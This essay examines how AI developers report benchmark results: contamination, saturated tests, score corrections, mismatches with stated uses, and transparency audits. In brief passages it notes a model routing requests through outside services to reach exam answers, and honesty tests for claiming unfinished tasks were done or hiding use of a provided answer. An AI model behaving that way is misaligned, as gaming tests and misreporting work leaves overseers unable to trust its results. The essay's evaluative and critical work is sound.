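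Anthropic took three precautions. It blocked websites known to discuss the exam and published the list in an appendix to the card. It let the model open only addresses that had come up in its searches or on pages it had read, because in earlier tests a model that could choose any address could send requests through outside services. It also had Claude Opus 5 read every transcript and flag answers that seemed to come from a source about the exam. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong.

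A blocklist covers only the sites someone thought of, and it doesn't address answers in the training data. But because Anthropic published the list, outsiders can look for missing sites or repeat the test under the same conditions.

Anthropic also disclosed possible contamination in its results on ArXivMath, a benchmark that takes its questions from recent mathematics papers. In June, Anthropic chose questions from March and April to avoid overlap with the model's training data. In September, it used 49 questions from June papers, although the training data for Mythos 5.1 may include that month. Anthropic warns that it hasn't checked for contamination and can't rule it out.

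Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on those questions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%. The gap is about two questions, so a model remembering two or three of the papers could explain it. The warning about this is in the test's description, so anyone who copied only the score would miss it.

### Scores that later tests didn't match

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that developed the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%.

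OpenAI's and Epoch's tests differed in several ways. OpenAI let the model use much more computing power for its best result. Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, while the earlier set had 180. OpenAI had also changed the model before release, tuning it for everyday use and speed. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to Epoch's.

OpenAI's 25% came from testing an expensive, unreleased version, so there is no need to assume that the company invented it. The score was useful evidence of where the technology was heading, but it was more than twice what the released version scored. OpenAI could have avoided most of the confusion by rerunning the test on the released version and publishing that score at launch. Leading models have since far exceeded both scores, but customers can still be misled in the same way whenever a developer announces results months before a release.

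In 2026, Claude Fable 5's rank depended on how testers counted refusals, because its safeguards blocked some test questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself. It was at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, but fell significantly when refusals counted as failures. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and gave it a score of 53%. Anthropic's June table lists 59.0% without tools, but that score is for Mythos 5.

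ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which is meant to catch misuse, would have kept ARC Prize's secret questions on the developer's servers, and ARC Prize wanted to prevent contamination. The rule therefore delayed an independent check of the model.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the highest achievable score. It can still identify a weak model, but it can't show which strong model is better.

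Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, which leaves about 12 wrong answers. Anthropic declared the test saturated in June and planned to stop reporting it. ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, is also saturated. In Anthropic's September table, four models score between 96.5% and 98.5% on it, and the older Fable 5 scores highest. A buyer who ranked the models by these scores would choose an older model because of a one-point lead.

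A benchmark can start to saturate well below 100%. The best OpenAI model scores only 58.3 on HealthBench, yet OpenAI believes the test is near its "noise ceiling", the point at which differences between models mostly reflect random variation. The five OpenAI models in its table score between 55.8 and 58.3. On the newer HealthBench Professional, the same models range from 51.8 to 64.7. OpenAI also found that gains on the professional test predicted gains on its other, unpublished health tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. A hospital that looked only at HealthBench might buy the cheap GPT-5.6 Luna, which trails GPT-6 Astra by 2.5 points on that test but by 9 points on HealthBench Professional.

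Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can reach. Experts who checked CritPt, the physics test, for Anthropic corrected the wording of 31 of its 71 problems. A model that failed the original version of one of those problems may have understood the physics. The corrected version is a better test, but Anthropic's results on it aren't comparable with published results on the original.

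Tests become saturated as models improve, so saturation alone doesn't imply deception. But the results flatter a model when its developer fills a launch page with scores above 95% and leaves out the tests that are still difficult. Dropping a saturated test is also a problem, because readers lose a comparison with older models. OpenAI handled this well by reporting both health tests and recommending the newer one.

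### Wrong scores and their correction

OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September 2026. Its change log gives the date and the reason, a misconfiguration, but not the earlier scores. The new score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7. A reader who didn't save the first version can't tell from the log how large the error was or whether it had raised or lowered the scores.

The original scores had been public for 19 days. Suppose a clinic considered only models with at least 62 points, and Astra's first published score was 60 (an invented figure). The clinic would have rejected Astra and had no reason to look at the system card again. Because developers copy each other's scores, a rival's table or a comparison website could also keep showing the old score long after OpenAI replaced it.

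In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its description of how it had graded BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, but didn't change the scores. The original description included a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the published tests. For 16 days, anyone who followed that description would have graded answers differently from Anthropic, and might have blamed the model or their own software if their results didn't match.

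The log entry for that correction gives the wrong section number for BenchCAD, 8.15.4 instead of the 8.16.4 listed in the table of contents.

In another entry, dated 11 June, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best at running a simulated vending business from "max effort" to "high effort". A company that had followed the original text might have paid for extra reasoning that made the results worse.

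None of these errors seems intended to make a model look better. The developers found or accepted the mistakes, fixed them within three weeks and dated each change. A card without a change log may contain just as many errors, and its readers have no way to find out. Trusting OpenAI or Anthropic less because they list their corrections would be a mistake, since it would reward developers for making changes silently.

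With a dated log of corrections, customers can see whether a score was corrected after they made a decision and work out whether to reconsider it. Each entry should give the old score, the new score, the cause and the other results affected. An insurer that had chosen a model by a margin of five points could then see that a correction of half a point didn't affect its choice.

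## Do the reported benchmarks test the intended uses?

Google recommends Gemini 3.7 Flash for four kinds of work, and the test results on the same page partly show how well the model does them. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 for three kinds of work, but the results in its summary mostly measure something else.

Google DeepMind's August 2026 card for Gemini 3.7 Flash lists 17 tests and a composite index directly above the intended uses. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which followed three weeks later, builds on this model and has much the same stated uses. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 summary instead reports safety and honesty tests, and refers readers to the system card for capability scores. The table pairs each stated use with the test on the same page that most closely matches it.

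| Model | Stated use | Nearest test on the page | What the test covers | What the page leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Agentic workflows | OSWorld 2.0: 47.9% | Operating a computer | Whether the model notices its mistakes and asks for help |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Complex video reasoning | LVBench: 85.4% | Understanding long videos | Live video, such as a security camera's |
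| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Coding tasks | DeepSWE: 65.3% | Long software engineering tasks | Looking after a company's own code for months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Enterprise workflows | AutomationBench: 30.4% | Automating business workflows | Results by language; processes that last for weeks |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None | BioMysteryBench, LABBench2 | Biology research | Whether Google recommends the model to biologists |
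| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Everyday tasks with a clear scope | About 4,100 simulated sessions | Misleading behavior, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task | How often the model finishes the task |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Fixing bugs | Programming tasks with the answer within reach | Whether the model tells the user that it used the answer | How often it can fix a bug unaided |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Documents, slides and spreadsheets | None | Nothing | Whether the contents and formulas are right |
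| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | 1,350 pairs of political requests | Even treatment of opposing views | Which products need this |

Anthropic's summary includes Sonnet 5.5's score of 97.9% for political even-handedness, but not how often the model's spreadsheets are correct. The capability scores are one click away, in Section 8 of the system card, and readers have to work out which of them are relevant to spreadsheets.

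A model can score poorly on a benchmark that tests one of its intended uses. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 30.4% on AutomationBench, which was the best score in Google's table but a low one for a model that Google calls "well-suited" for enterprises. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google DeepMind had recommended for "multi-week enterprise processes", scored 17.0% on the same test. Google may have had simpler processes in mind than the ones in the test, but it doesn't say so.

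Google does not describe any test in the August table as lasting for weeks. Good results on short tasks are weak evidence of how a model will do on long ones, because errors accumulate. A model with a 95% chance of getting each day's work right has only a 36% chance of completing 20 working days without a mistake.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

A model that scores higher on a test may not have become better at the ability the test is named after. That depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people say it measures.

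Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, is a good illustration. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8% on version 2.1 and 14.9% on version 3.0. Neither figure is the share of command-line jobs that the model can do for a company, because each depends on how hard the chosen tasks were. But both versions put the four models that took them in the same order: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash. So the test seems fairly good evidence of which model is better at this sort of work, and poor evidence of how much of the work a model can take over. (Even the 85.8% isn't settled. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the older model 81.6% on version 2.1.)

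Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities don't just duplicate each other's results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

The tests in Google's table that come closest to office work agree much less well than the two versions of Terminal-Bench:

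| Test | Google's description | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Knowledge work | 1525 | 1598 | 1578 | 1628 |
| GDP.pdf | Expert PDF document comprehension | 34.0% | 28.0% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| AutomationBench | Enterprise workflow automation | 30.4% | 10.7% | 23.6% | Not listed |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Complex legal workflows | 90.7% | 90.1% | 85.2% | Not listed |

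Meta's Muse Spark comes first on GDPval-AA and last on GDP.pdf, and Gemini does the reverse. Some of this may be chance, since Google gives no margins of error. More likely, "enterprise workflows" covers several abilities, such as writing a good report and reading a badly scanned contract, and a model that is good at one isn't necessarily good at another.

Our insurer needs both legal skill and accurate document reading, because legal skill won't fix a refusal letter that relies on a misread exclusion clause in the policy. The 90.7% for legal workflows is somewhat relevant, since a refusal letter is a legal document of a sort, but Gemini got only 34.0% on the test of reading PDF documents.

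Weak links between tests and the abilities they are meant to measure are also common in the research literature. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and what evidence its makers gave for their claims. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. About 27% of the benchmarks used convenience samples, which are tasks chosen because they were easy to get, such as questions from existing exams.

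Exam questions are convenient to use as benchmarks, but they are written to suit exams and may not test the intended use. Mathematics contests that ban calculators use numbers that work out neatly, while an insurer has to handle excesses, exchange rates and part-payments that don't. A model could therefore do very well on the contest and still miscalculate a €1,847.36 settlement.

The review's percentages don't apply directly to release documents, because it covered benchmarks from academic conferences, while several in Google's table come from companies, including Artificial Analysis and Google itself. The company benchmarks might be better or worse, and the review's checklist of good practice would be a reasonable way to assess them.

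### Tests built from professional work

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work closer to real jobs. It chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and asked people in each occupation, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task comes with reference files, and the model must produce something a client or manager could use, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other experts from the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

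This benchmark is far closer to Anthropic's "documents, slides, and spreadsheets" than any exam is. Its graders compare the model with a competent person, which is a sensible standard.

But GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work hard. The model receives a complete assignment and submits one answer. In a real claims department, a file may be missing a receipt, a claimant may change their story, and someone has to notice if an earlier letter promised something different. GDPval also covers only work done on a computer, and claims handling isn't one of its 44 occupations.

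The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation. If a model matched the professional on about half of an occupation's five tasks, the margin of error would be roughly 44 percentage points either way. The public set can therefore support a claim about professional work in general, but hardly one about a single occupation such as accounting.

The version of GDPval that developers now quote most often is GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis. It was designed to have a language model compare the results, which makes testing dozens of models affordable. OpenAI also tried automated grading, and its grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not much less than the 71% of the time that two human experts agreed with each other. Even experts, then, often disagree about which report is better.

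GDPval-AA rates models on the same kind of scale as Arena, so Muse Spark's 103-point lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash means the grader would prefer Muse Spark's work about 64% of the time. The rating doesn't measure whether either model's work is good enough to send. It helps an insurer that has already decided to use a model choose which one, but an insurer still deciding whether any model is good enough needs a comparison with its own handlers.

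More specialised tests are appearing. According to tbreak, Google reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash beat its predecessor on a finance test from the company Vals and on a legal test from Harvey. These results are more useful to a bank or a law firm than a general rating. Nobody seems to have built a similar test for Finnish travel claims, and nobody may ever build one because the market is so small.

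### Health scores and rules on medical use

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. For each one, doctors listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A language model checks the answer against the list. GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder professional version is 64.7 after OpenAI's correction.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited customers from providing tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic's policy also treats healthcare as a high-risk use that requires a qualified reviewer.

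A cynic might say that OpenAI advertises its models' medical ability and then disowns it. I don't think the two texts conflict, though.

 The score describes average performance over many conversations, and the rule decides who has to catch the mistakes in a particular one.

The score also doesn't measure the share of answers that are safe, because an unsafe answer can still earn most of the points. Suppose the list for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, and 8, 7 and 5 points for other useful advice. An answer that covers everything except the ambulance gets 20 of the 30 points, or 67%, which is higher than Astra's average even though the omission could kill someone.

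A clinic could reasonably use the score to shortlist models for drafting replies that a doctor then checks. The score doesn't justify letting the model advise patients alone, because the test ends when the model has answered and doesn't cover whether a frightened patient understands the answer, leaves out a symptom or ignores the advice. A 2025 position paper by Ahmed Alaa and six co-authors, cited in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, argued that medical benchmarks should put construct validity first.

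Medical-device regulators tie evidence to intended use much more closely. The US Food and Drug Administration considers the seller's objective intent, which it can infer from labels, advertising and how the company sells the product. EU device law defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, and requires the manufacturer's clinical evaluation to support that purpose.

If a company built Astra into an app and advertised that the app recognises skin cancer in photographs, a regulator would want to know how often it misses a cancer in photographs like those its customers will take. A score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional doesn't measure that. A small-print disclaimer that the app is "not medical advice" probably wouldn't help the company much, given the advertisement.

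The order of steps in this regime is worth copying for AI models. The company first names the use, the user and the conditions, and then collects evidence for that use. AI developers tend to run the popular benchmarks first and describe the uses separately. It would be unreasonable to apply the full regime to every use of a general-purpose model, since making slide decks, for example, doesn't require a clinical trial.

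### Scores for a version the customer can't use

A benchmark can test the intended use but be run on a different configuration from the one customers use. Anthropic offers most customers only Fable, whose extra safeguards block some subjects, but some scores in its September card come from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic labels the scores with the name of the configuration tested.

The model label matters more for some scores than for others. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on recent mathematics papers, and a Fable customer can probably expect about the same because mathematics isn't one of the blocked subjects. Fable 5.1 itself scored 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, so that result reflects the configuration a programmer would use.

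Customers can misread benchmark scores in biology and cybersecurity. A Mythos score in these fields measures performance on tasks that Fable will often decline. A Fable score may partly reflect the Opus models that took over the blocked tasks. A drug company would need to know what share of the tasks Fable answered itself, which it can't tell from the model name on the score.

Google measured Neon's cybersecurity scores with the security filters off, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. Neon scored 48.3% on ExploitGym and 70.7% on CWE-Bench v2. Kavukcuoglu presents Neon as a model for complex coding and analysis, so these tests also don't match a stated use. Like Astra's ExploitBench score, the results are a poor guide to how the ordinary version will perform for a security team. Google has a separate cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Carbon with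 fewer guardrails, which Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, reports is open only to selected defenders.

Default settings can cause a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Neon scores 61 on Artificial Analysis' composite index at its highest effort setting, one point above Carbon, but 59.6 at its default setting, just below Carbon. The 61 therefore doesn't apply to customers who keep the default setting.

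Anthropic usefully tested Sonnet 5.5 in two of the settings where people use it. It measured how often the model acknowledges other points of view on political topics, both through the API with no added instructions and on Anthropic's website, where the model follows the company's standing instructions. The rate was 41.4% through the API and 60.2% on the website. A company building a news assistant on the API can see that it will start from the lower figure, and that adding good instructions might raise it.

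### What an average hides

Google DeepMind lists "multi-lingual performance" among the areas in which it evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the card's results table has no row for it. The list for Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer includes languages. Google points to separate methodology pages for additional benchmarks, but the only multilingual result on the cards is the safety result that got worse in September.

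Composite indices hide even more. In the August table, Muse Spark 1.2 has 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and Gemini 3.7 Flash has 56, but Gemini scored more than twice as high on reading PDF documents. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the ten tests in a more recent version of the index, which include GDPval-AA and GDP.pdf but also research-level physics and scientific programming. An insurer has no use for the physics result and can exclude it only by going back to the separate scores.

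Differences between groups of users are harder to find, because somebody has to design a test for them. Anthropic's political test does this by pairing versions of the same request from two opposing perspectives, and a grader checks whether the model gives both the same quality of help. The insurer could do the same by running one claim twice, first under a Finnish name and then under a Somali one, and comparing the letters. An average score for letter quality would not reveal such a difference, and testing a few hundred pairs would cost very little.

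Average scores also hide rare, severe errors, because most benchmarks count every error equally. Suppose model A makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 letters, all of them clumsy sentences that cost €10 each to fix. Model B makes 30 mistakes, of which 20 are clumsy sentences and ten are wrongful refusals that cost €1,000 each in complaints and compensation. B scores higher, at 97% to A's 95%, but its mistakes cost €10,200, compared with €500 for A's.

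### No developer can test every use

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that customers use a general-purpose model for thousands of things, and nobody can write a benchmark for each. A model's abilities also tend to improve together. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat 3.6 Flash on nearly every row of Google's table, so a customer with an unusual task could reasonably guess that the newer model would do better on it too.

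The guess is good for comparing two versions of the same model. It's much less reliable for comparing models from different developers, as the office tests show, and it doesn't help determine whether the model is good enough.

Few people are asking developers to report benchmarks for thousands of uses. Google named four uses for Gemini 3.7 Flash and had already run tests relevant to all of them. Matching the tests to the uses would have taken an afternoon. Anthropic named three uses for Sonnet 5.5 and could put one relevant score from the system card next to each.

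A reasonable rule would require a developer who recommends a model for a use to give the closest test result or say that it has none. The result should come from the version customers get, at a setting they can choose. If the test covers only part of the use, the developer should name the largest part the test leaves out. For uses where a mistake could injure someone or make them lose a home, a job or an insurance payment, the developer should report how often the model made a serious mistake and who judged it, as well as an average.

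For "enterprise workflows", Google could write: "Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 30.4% on a private test of workflow automation, so customers should plan for a person to check its work. We haven't tested processes that last longer than a day, and we have no results by language." The score is real, but the second sentence is a guess at what Google would have to admit. Google might lose a few sales by publishing this, but the insurer could go straight to testing the drafts without first considering whether to automate the whole process.

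## How complete are the disclosures, and would standard formats help?

Nearly every leading developer publishes test scores and a list of forbidden uses, but few publish enough for an outsider to repeat a test. Standard formats would make scores easier to find and compare and missing information easier to notice, but they can't make developers supply that information.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

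*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its flagship model, what it discloses about the model, and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public sources. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, after which scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

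The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Those averages overstate how much companies' behavior changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and some of the revised ones are stricter. For example, in 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and the four new ones averaged 21.5. Among eight companies in both editions (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer), the average fell from 52.9 to 47.1, a drop of about 6 points instead of 17.

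Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 Amazon told customers that it would announce new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it disclosed no such protocol for its Nova models, so an insurer building on Nova would have known less about when it would need to retest. OpenAI had earlier described how it used human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings and bans to enforce its usage policy. Its system card for o3 included much less about enforcement.

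The table gives results for six of the companies. The acceptable-use indicators cover permitted and prohibited users, permitted and prohibited uses, the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and regional differences. The capability indicators cover the abilities a company trained for, its test results, the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and the overlap between training and test data.

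| Company | Total (out of 100) | Acceptable use (out of 5) | Capabilities (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 3 | 1 |

(The paper also gives Anthropic's total as 43 and Meta's as 28 in places, but only the figures in the table fit its overall average.)

All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, and 12 published capability results at release. Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts for repeating their tests, and no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each earned only one capability point, for publishing scores.

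A company can earn a point for acceptable use by publishing its rules, even if customers can't apply them. The scores also cover flagship models from May 2025, such as Claude 4 and o3, which their developers have since replaced.

### One subject under 97 headings

A company comparing many models may struggle to find information even when developers have published it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Software that groups similar names put information about usage under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Some of the 97 probably introduce instructions for running a model rather than a statement of what it is for, but a company that searched for "intended use" would still miss some relevant sections.

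The team also scored 50 models automatically. For each topic, a search tool collected public documents, and three language models classified the information by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total.

At that price, anyone could repeat the survey every week. Its accuracy is harder to assess, because Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers. If each of the three language models wrongly called a vague passage "detailed" 20% of the time, majority voting would cut the error rate to about 10% if their errors were independent, but wouldn't reduce it if all three made the same mistakes.

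Wan and colleagues have better evidence on what software can do, because they searched for information on six companies both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found more than the people did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, which took an expert to notice. Automated searches are therefore good for finding documents, but scores that no person has checked may be too generous.

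The Atlas also measures something different from what our insurer needs. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of a model's score, and intended use makes up 10%. General benchmarks and usage policies are not scored separately, so a developer could get full marks without publishing any coding or document-reading results.

### Silent developers or an incomplete database?

In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues compiled a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

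That figure is partly due to developers not disclosing information and partly due to gaps in the database's coverage. The team fills the database with converted test records, copied leaderboards and volunteer contributions. If a developer reports the temperature in an appendix but the software copies only the score from a leaderboard, the temperature field stays blank.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The outsiders' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers' filled 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers document their tests less well. That may be true, but a figure of exactly zero suggests that the software also misses settings in developers' documents.

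The database's coverage matters even more for the finding that the typical benchmark has only three of 28 documentation fields filled in, or 10.7%. The database holds a full description of only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The 10.7% figure therefore mostly reflects descriptions that nobody has yet added to the database.

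Errors in matching names can also distort the results. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, the software identified 77.4% correctly. If it treats two names for one benchmark as two benchmarks, each may appear to have only one reporter, which would inflate the share of pairs with a single reporter (98.2%). Treating different models or benchmarks as one has the opposite effect. The database lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on the same test, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two testers may have used different models.

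GPT-5's profile is less vulnerable to these problems because 19 organisations contributed results, and only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI. However, 202 of the 213 results lack at least one basic setting. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. That difference of 71 problems is far too large to be due to chance. A company that required a score of 95% would accept or reject GPT-5 depending on which website it read.

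*ES-Trace* (2026) audited what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of code-generation models. Following the links in model cards turned up evidence that the cards themselves lacked, but information about labour remained scarce. An auditor who follows the links can say with much more confidence that a developer never published something than one who reads only the model cards.

### What three developers left out of their biology tests

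Reading a few documents closely avoids most of these problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses a checklist called STREAM to assess what they say about tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Two of the three researchers usually assessed each test separately, all three settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication.

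At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part. But the reporting on individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test of laboratory protocols, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google met at most five of 19.

Each developer left out something that another had included. For a virology test, Google gave margins of error but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no margins of error. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three tests and was possibly level with them on the others. Google's chart showed only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

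OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. On a harder version, which the test's makers recommended only after OpenAI's report, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

None of the three reports included an example question for any test, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without an example question, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's private 33-question test on biological weapons measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

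These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so other companies' reports were probably worse. They are also more than a year old, and all three graders had helped write the checklist.

### Where the audits agree and clash

The audits all show that developers publish results much more readily than methods. Wan's team found only two companies that published code and prompts, Reuel's team rarely found basic settings, and Reed's team found no full account of how anyone ran a test. The Index and the STREAM comparison are the stronger evidence, because people read the documents.

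The Index and the Atlas differ most on xAI, which scored 14 out of 100 in the Index and about 80% in the Atlas. The Index assessed Grok 3, whereas the documents Mamirov's team reviewed included a newer card for Grok 4.1. That card concentrates on refusals, misuse and resistance to attack, which the Atlas weights heavily. A third of the Index covers data, computing power and other inputs to training, about which xAI disclosed very little. Automated scoring may also have widened the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

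Findings on usage policies also seem to conflict. All 13 companies in the Index disclosed their policies, but Chae and colleagues found a reference to one for only about a fifth of popular open-weight models. Both results can be right, because a company can publish a policy on its website without mentioning it on a model's card.

### Three proposed formats

Researchers have proposed several standard formats, and two of them have confusingly similar names.

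*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that the developer writes and links wherever people get the model. It lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, each ability with its benchmark, scoring rule and prompting method, safety results, and any outside risk assessment. The languages field would help our insurer most. The release announcement for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, mentioned training in 119 languages, but Dhar and colleagues worked out from the benchmarks that the tests covered 63, including Finnish and Swedish. They couldn't find out which languages Google had tested for Gemini Flash 2.0.

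*Evaluation Cards* is the public website for Reuel's database. Software fills in most of it because developers have rarely adopted forms that must be completed by hand. Each score can be traced from a family of benchmarks down to the exact subset and scoring rule. The site flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores with a single source and conflicting results, but it doesn't grade developers. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the site, lets anyone with a source report a wrong or missing number, and it keeps a record of corrections.

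STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks so far. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts, some from AI companies. Developers can use its three-page template to write reports, and outsiders can grade reports against the criteria. The criteria include details that any benchmark report needs, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test.

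| | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of one record | A model and its main results | A score and its source | A chemical or biological test |
| Who fills it in | The developer | Mostly software, with contributors | The developer or tester |
| Most useful to the insurer | Languages tested | Whether others got the same score | Safeguards active during the test |
| Use so far | Three examples by its designers | A public site with results from 30 organisations | A comparison of three reports by three of its designers |

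There is little sign that leading developers have adopted any of these formats for their own release documents. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to establish whether EvalCards are useful. Reuel's team is working to integrate the records with Hugging Face, which could let people see them where they already choose models.

### One score written out in full

Reuel and colleagues reproduce the database record for a score by Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The first seven rows below come from that record, and the last three are facts a fuller entry would need.

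| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Benchmark | GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice science questions |
| Score | 84.3% of answers correct |
| Tester | Writer, Inc., listed as a third party |
| Date | 18 April 2026 |
| Harness | Writer's own, called wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Copy of the questions | A named dataset on Hugging Face |
| Temperature and answer limit | Not given |
| Number of runs | Not given, but probably one |
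| Margin of error | Not given; about 5 points either way |

The last two entries are inferences. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the unrounded score in the record exactly matches 167 correct answers. This suggests a single run, because an average over several runs would probably not match a whole number of correct answers. The margin then follows from the usual formula for 198 questions.

The software linked the score to a broader benchmark than the one Writer ran. The attached description is for the full GPQA set of 448 questions, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly calculate a margin of 3.4 points. A person filling in the form would probably have caught the error.

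The "third party" label also needs qualifying, because Writer is independent of Moonshot AI but sells its own language models and so has a commercial interest in the market.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

The extra work is a weak reason not to document tests that a developer has already run. The developer already knows the settings, the model version and the number of questions, because it needed them to run the test. If writing these down took 15 minutes for each of 100 scores, the total would be 25 hours, which is very little compared with the work of writing a system card of several hundred pages. Extra work is a much stronger reason not to demand new tests, such as separate results in 60 languages, especially from a small company.

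Trade secrets are a more serious concern, but mainly for information about training. Anthropic called information proprietary for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could help rivals work out its methods. That is plausible even though IBM scored 95, because IBM's small Granite models have fewer valuable secrets. A rival would probably learn little from the temperature setting of a mathematics test or from a list of languages tested.

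Developers can also reasonably worry that published test questions will end up in future training data, but publishing one example exposes little of a test. If Anthropic published one of its 33 questions, a model that memorised the answer would gain at most 3 percentage points, and Anthropic could prevent this by excluding the question from later scores.

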